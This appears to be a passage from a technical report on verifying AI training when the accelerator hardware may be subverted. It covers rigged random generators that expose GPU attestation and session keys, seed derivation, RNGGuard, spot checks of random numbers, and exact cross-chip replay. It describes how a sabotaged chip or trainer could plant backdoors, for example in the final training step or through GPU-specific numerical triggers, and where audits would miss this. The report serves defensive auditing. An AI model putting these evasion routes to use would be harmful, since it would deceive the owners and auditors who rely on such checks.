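If the GPU signs with ECDSA, as its elliptic-curve keys suggest, a saboteur who controlled a few bits of each secret nonce could collect reports and calculate the attestation key. The saboteur could then sign a false report for a GPU running altered firmware. Someone with the identity key, which certifies attestation keys, could also certify new ones.

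The owner does contribute to the session keys. The NVIDIA driver in the protected virtual machine carries out a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GPU's firmware, and each side supplies a secret number. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the two sides derive from the result, including 32 for the engines that copy data into and out of the GPU.

However, the owner's contribution does not protect against a rigged GPU generator. In joint key generation, an attacker needs both secret numbers, but in Diffie-Hellman either one is enough, as the example with 4 and 11 showed. Someone who could predict the GPU's number and had recorded the exchange could calculate all 44 keys, even if the driver's number was perfectly random. The resulting secret can therefore be unsafe even when a chip has proved that it used outside randomness.

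| Secret | How the GPU gets it | Can the owner contribute? | What a saboteur who knew it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | NVIDIA burns it into fuses | No | Certify a false attestation key |
| Attestation key | From the fused secret and firmware measurements | No | Sign false reports on the GPU's state |
| Session keys | From a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the driver | Yes, but either side's secret number is enough to calculate them | Read or alter data between the CPU and GPU |

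According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the driver can load only once each time the GPU starts, and a reset wipes the session keys. If a server runs for months without a reset, one predictable number could expose all the model weights, prompts and training data that cross the connection in that time.

The saboteur would also need access to the encrypted traffic. The operator of a rented server could record it, but an outsider would have to break into the server or get physical access to the hardware. A GPU vendor wouldn't need to rig the generator to get the data, because the GPU has to decrypt the data to work on it and the vendor writes the GPU's firmware. A rigged generator is more useful to someone who altered only the noise circuit at the factory and has an accomplice with access to the server.

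NVIDIA's design removes one random choice. Its encryption method, AES-GCM, needs a new starting value for every message. Each side keeps a counter, and the receiver uses its own count instead of a value chosen by the sender. If the GPU tried to hide information by picking a different starting value, decryption would fail.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the exchange and the encryption but does not mention the GPU's random number generator or describe any way for the owner to add entropy to it. The paper covers both the H100's generation and the newer Blackwell chips, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says that the attestation process for a single GPU is identical in both.

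An assessor could look for more detail in the security policy that accompanies the H100's government certification (certificate 5446, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*). The most useful facts would be which generator supplies the GPU's secret number for the session, which entropy sources feed that generator, and how the GPU chooses the nonces for its signatures.

True2F shows that new firmware alone can add joint key generation to an existing device. But NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an owner cannot make this change without NVIDIA's cooperation.

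The CPU also creates secrets that the owner cannot inspect. On a server with AMD processors, each protected virtual machine has its own temporary key for encrypting memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud show this key in a register inside the CPU. Anyone who could predict the key and read the encrypted memory could decrypt the virtual machine's data. A buyer considering AMD's accelerators should ask AMD which keys those chips generate internally and whether the owner can contribute randomness to them in a way that an outsider can check.

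## Delivering the randomness to the accelerator and checking that it was used

Training seeds are easier to protect than the keys an accelerator makes for itself, because the owner can create the seeds on another machine and keep a copy. But at access level 4, the accelerator expands the seed and runs the training, so it can swap the seed or alter the numbers generated from it, even if the owner mixed the entropy sources well. To detect this, the owner has to work out what a sound chip would have produced from the same seed and compare that with the accelerator's output.

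### Deriving and recording the seeds

The owner first makes one secret master seed of 256 bits on a machine that the accelerator cannot read, and publishes a hash of it before training starts. Every other seed comes from the master seed through HMAC, the hash construction mentioned earlier:

seed = HMAC(master seed, label)

The label is a short text such as "initial weights" or "data order, epoch 3". Someone who learns one derived seed cannot feasibly calculate the master seed or any other derived seed, so the owner can give an auditor the seed for the data order and keep the one for privacy noise secret. Because each label produces a separate seed, a developer can add an augmentation step that draws extra random numbers without changing the initial weights or data order.

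The software has to shorten the derived seeds to 64 bits for PyTorch's ordinary generator, which is acceptable for shuffling but not for privacy noise.

The published hash prevents anyone from swapping the master seed later, but a dishonest trainer could have tried many seeds beforehand and kept the one they preferred. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed calculating the seed from hashes of all the training examples and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing one bit of one example then gives an unrelated data order, so the trainer cannot tailor examples to their places in the order. The trainer can still try all 4.3 billion values of the extra number, but replacing it with a beacon value named in advance would remove that choice.

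The host should decide the data order, so that the accelerator receives finished batches and never selects the examples. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from the decentralised machine learning company Gensyn, describes how to do this for a language model that outsiders can audit step by step. The data loader shuffles the files from each source, then the documents in each file, using seeds that combine the run's main seed with the source's name, the epoch and the file. It hashes the name with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash can give a different value each time the program starts, which would change the order without any error message.

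The order also has to stay the same when the number of GPUs changes, because an auditor may have only one. Open-1B's loader cuts the data into a numbered sequence of chunks before assigning them to GPUs. With R GPUs, chunk m goes to GPU m mod R. Chunk 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

The owner should keep a log on storage that the accelerator cannot alter. The log should include the labels, the dataset's hash, the software versions, the chip models, every restart, and a hash of the model's state after each step. Restarts are easy to overlook. Engineering problems split Open-1B's run into seven segments, and the team compared hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that each restart had continued correctly.

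### Making the software use the seeds

A library may still take random numbers from another source. To address this, RNGGuard, the tool by Prabhu and colleagues, first scans the source code for every function that depends, directly or indirectly, on PyTorch's core random functions. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces those core functions in memory with its own versions. Developers only have to import RNGGuard before the libraries it protects.

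In static mode, RNGGuard supplies a generator seeded by the operating system to any call that lacks one, and switches privacy noise to a cryptographic generator. In dynamic mode, it also tests the numbers while the program runs, 100 at a time, and warns if the P-value is below 0.01.

The team measured how much RNGGuard slowed one epoch of training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. For ordinary training, static mode raised the time from 15 to 22 seconds, an increase of 47%, and dynamic mode raised it to 132 seconds. For training with privacy noise, static mode increased the time by 16.5% and dynamic mode by 650%. Most of the slowdown in dynamic mode came from making the GPU wait for tests on the CPU. In further runs with privacy noise, training took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds in dynamic mode. Letting training continue during the tests reduced this to 374 seconds, and testing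 only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108.

Static mode is the better choice. Dynamic mode caught a planted fault that drew initial weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, but static analysis can catch it too, because the altered function calls the wrong core function. Dynamic mode would also raise regular false alarms in a long run, because even a perfect generator's output sometimes falls below the threshold.

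The cryptographic generator is a weak point for anyone who needs privacy noise today. Prabhu and colleagues found only one that PyTorch supports, an outdated add-on called torchcsprng. Opacus relies on this add-on, which runs AES in counter mode on the CPU or GPU. Teams that stay on older versions of Opacus and PyTorch to keep it working may miss security fixes in both. They could instead build the add-on from source or generate the noise on the host with another library.

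RNGGuard works entirely in software, which leaves several threats open. It takes its seeds from the operating system, so a weak entropy pool weakens RNGGuard. It replaces Python functions, so compiled code that calls a generator directly could bypass it. A run also cannot be repeated unless the owner records the seeds RNGGuard supplies or passes a labelled generator to every call. Most importantly for a buyer who distrusts the hardware, the accelerator still runs the replacement functions, and no Python code can make a subverted chip execute them correctly.

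### Generating the numbers on the host

The owner could avoid the accelerator's generator by making all the random numbers on the host and sending them to the accelerator. Bandwidth is less of an obstacle than it may seem. An H100's PCIe 5.0 link to its host carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, was trained on 48 H100s and took a median of 28 seconds per training step for most of its run.

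The model's initial weights take up 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. One link could carry them in a twentieth of a second, and the owner has to send them only once. Privacy noise requires one number per parameter at every step. At four bytes each, these numbers take up 6.4 gigabytes, which the same link would take a tenth of a second to carry.

Dropout would require far more randomness. Open-1B doesn't use it, but applying it once in each of the model's 24 layers would take about 232 billion random decisions per step. Stored as four-byte numbers, these would fill 928 gigabytes, or about 19 gigabytes per GPU, which each GPU's link could carry in a third of a second. Generating them would be harder, because each of the six servers would have to produce about 155 gigabytes per step, which would take more than three minutes at RDRAND's maximum rate. A software generator could be faster, but it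 would still occupy many CPU cores with work that Philox does on the GPU with little overhead.

Generating random numbers on the host and sending them to the accelerator adds little protection at level 4, because a subverted accelerator can overwrite numbers it receives as easily as numbers it makes. Host generation is worthwhile for the data order and the initial weights, where it adds almost no overhead, and for privacy noise if the accelerator has no suitable generator. Even then, the accelerator holds the true gradients, so the noise can't protect them from a vendor that can extract data from its own chip. For everything else, the owner can let the accelerator generate the numbers and check them afterward.

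### Spot checks

A counter-based generator such as Philox makes these checks easy, because an auditor with the seed can calculate any value on a laptop without calculating the ones before it.

If a chip has altered a fraction f of its values and the auditor checks n of them at random, the probability of missing every altered value is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the chip altered 0.1% of the values (f = 0.001), about 4,600 checks (n) would find at least one altered value with 99% probability. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many values the chip produced, but it rises as f falls. A chip that altered one value in a million would require about 4.6 million checks. That is still quick with Philox, and for the initial weights the owner can compare every value.

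The auditor must choose the positions after the chip has submitted its values, or at least a hash of them. If the chip received the positions in advance, it could give correct values there and wrong ones everywhere else. For the same reason, the auditor should not use the suspect chip's random numbers to choose the positions.

A chip that works correctly can still fail a poorly designed check. Donaghy and colleagues point out that on an NVIDIA GPU, the thread that draws a given number depends on how the software divides the work, so two GPUs can put the same Philox values in different places in a tensor. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that PyTorch's function for normally distributed noise gave inconsistent results for long inputs even with the same seed, and wrote their own dropout function to avoid this.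 Gensyn's library solves the problem by calculating the value at position i of a tensor directly from the seed and i.

Converting the integers to a bell curve can also cause mismatches. The common Box-Muller method turns two uniform numbers u₀ and u₁ into

z = √(−2 ln u₀) × cos(2πu₁)

and different chips may round the logarithm or the cosine differently. An auditor should therefore compare the integers exactly and allow only a tiny difference in the converted values.

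A more basic limit of spot checks is that a subverted accelerator can report the correct random numbers and then train with others. For example, it could return the correct dropout pattern when queried but switch off different units during training. The auditor has to repeat the training step and compare the resulting weights to detect this.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

Repeating a step exactly is difficult because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 16-bit arithmetic, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 gives 1 if the computer works from left to right. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, it gets 0, because their exact sum, −65,503, has no 16-bit representation and rounds to −65,504.

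GPUs split long sums among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split them differently. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) ran the same four-term calculation on two NVIDIA GPUs. The A100 returned 0.0020, correct to four decimal places, and the L40S returned 0. The researchers chose extreme numbers to make the effect visible, but training repeats such sums so often that tiny differences accumulate.

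A shared seed does not prevent this even on one type of GPU. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in short training runs that shared a seed but did not use the software's determinism settings, the losses matched for two steps and separated at the third.

Keeping the hardware and software fixed can remove the problem. According to *CRIUgpu* (2025), Megatron-LM, a framework for training large models, is meant to give identical checkpoints when the same run is repeated in the same environment. For inference, *DiFR* (2025) cites work that achieved identical results with GPU programs whose output doesn't depend on how many requests the server handles at once. But a buyer who distrusts a chip wants to repeat the work on a different one, and these methods don't guarantee that the results will match across chips.

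### Accepting small differences

In 2023, Choi and colleagues dealt with the problem by allowing a tolerance. The trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, W₀, retrains to the next, and compares the result Ŵ with the trainer's reported weights W:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)]

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. An error of 0.1 means that the two results are a tenth as far apart as the average distance they moved from the checkpoint.

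Retraining every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so Choi and colleagues also looked for a quicker way to identify suspicious segments. They found that a model temporarily remembers its most recent training examples unusually well. If a checkpoint shows no such memory of the data that supposedly produced it, the auditor retrains that segment. Testing 1% of the examples this way and checking the seed added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The tests caught several kinds of faked training record for a model with 124 million parameters, but they could not detect small amounts of secretly added data or small changes to the weights, either of which can be enough to plant a backdoor.

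Tolerances also become less useful as replays get longer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared reruns of a 150-million-parameter model with the original. On the paper's measure of distance, a rerun with the original seed was 1.15 from the original, while runs with different seeds were 1.41 apart. An auditor who had to accept a distance of 1.15 as honest would have little margin for detecting a substituted seed.

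Small numerical differences between GPUs can themselves be dangerous. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) showed that somebody who can alter a model before its owner deploys it can make it classify a chosen picture correctly on one type of GPU and wrongly on another. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts for almost all combinations of three image classifiers and five NVIDIA GPU configurations, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An owner could therefore test such a model on one GPU, find nothing wrong, and deploy it on another where it misclassifies the picture.

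This attack is easy to defend against, because one further training step on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. It targeted finished models, not replayed training, but it undermines the assumption that numerically close results are equally safe. An auditor who wants a firm guarantee therefore needs results that match bit for bit.

### Exact replay on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact matches in 2024 by having the trainer record how it rounded. Their trainer calculates each layer's output in 64-bit precision and rounds it to 32 bits, which usually removes the small differences between GPUs. Occasionally two GPUs get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs whether it rounded values near a boundary up or down, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

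With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The logs took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 100 for the classifier, although the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded choices in each step. The method had not been adapted to training spread across many machines. A dishonest trainer could also falsify some rounding choices. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives too little control to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave the question open.

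*Verde* needs no log because its library, RepOps, makes every supported GPU add numbers in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) report that this slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and a language model with a billion parameters by about 60%. A cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would need no second run, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

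When training can be replayed exactly, two companies can run the same training and compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, a referee finds the first step at which the runs diverged. Each company reports the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints, then reruns only the interval where the hashes first differ and divides it into 20 again. These reruns add up to about 5% of the original training. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and repeats only that.

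Arun and colleagues guarantee the right answer if at least one company is honest. A buyer worried about hardware needs at least one set of chips to be sound, because two honest companies that used accelerators with the same Trojan could agree on the same wrong result.

An auditor therefore needs to replay the work on another vendor's hardware, and two results from 2026 make this more practical. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix units in three generations of NVIDIA GPUs add and round, then simulated that arithmetic on a CPU. In a 16-term sum, for instance, Ampere adds the first eight products to the running total, then the other eight, while Hopper adds all 16 at once. The simulators matched the GPUs exactly on all 100,000 random pairs of small matrices tested.

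Hawkeye lets the original training run at full speed, with no special software. But Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into the replay of a whole model. It covers matrix multiplication but not complete operations such as attention, and its CPU version is slow.

Open-1B is the fullest demonstration so far. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps and published a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same result. An owner who distrusts NVIDIA can therefore check its GPUs' results on other hardware.

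On six servers, the reproducible software was 5.2 times slower than optimised PyTorch, processing about 217,000 tokens per second compared with 1.14 million. On one server it was 6.8 times slower. Hashing the model's state added about six seconds to every step, which brought the slowdown on six servers to 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues also used 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and the model ended with a somewhat higher loss than a version trained in the usual 16-bit format. These slowdowns are much larger than the 60% reported for *Verde*, probably in part because the team compared its software with a faster baseline.

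Gensyn plans to reduce the overhead of hashing by moving it from the host to the GPU. An owner who distrusts the GPU should still hash the finished weights on another machine, since a subverted chip could return the correct hash but output different weights. Everyone who audits Open-1B also relies on Gensyn's RepOps library, so a flaw in it could produce the same wrong result on every machine.

### How many steps to replay

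At the speed measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one of Open-1B's main training steps and more than two years to replay the whole run. Gensyn addresses this by dividing the steps among many volunteers.

An owner working alone would have to replay a sample of the training steps. If a chip had altered one step in a thousand, or 81 steps in all, replaying about 4,500 random steps would catch it with 99% probability. That is about 5.5% of the run, or 47 days' work for one H100. The same sample would have only a 5.5% chance of catching a chip that altered a single step. Replaying steps takes far more compute than checking random numbers, so an owner who can look for rare changes in the numbers may still miss rare changes in the steps.

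The harm one altered step can do depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker usually has to interfere repeatedly to do lasting damage to accuracy, though Shumailov's team found that tampering in one epoch left a trace 90 epochs later. A chip that can write arbitrary weights could insert a backdoor in one step, and the last step is the best time to do so because no later training can weaken the backdoor. The owner should therefore always replay the final steps and any step with an unusually large change in the weights, and replay a sample of the rest. A beacon value published after the run ends can select the sample, so that the attacker cannot predict during training which steps it will include.
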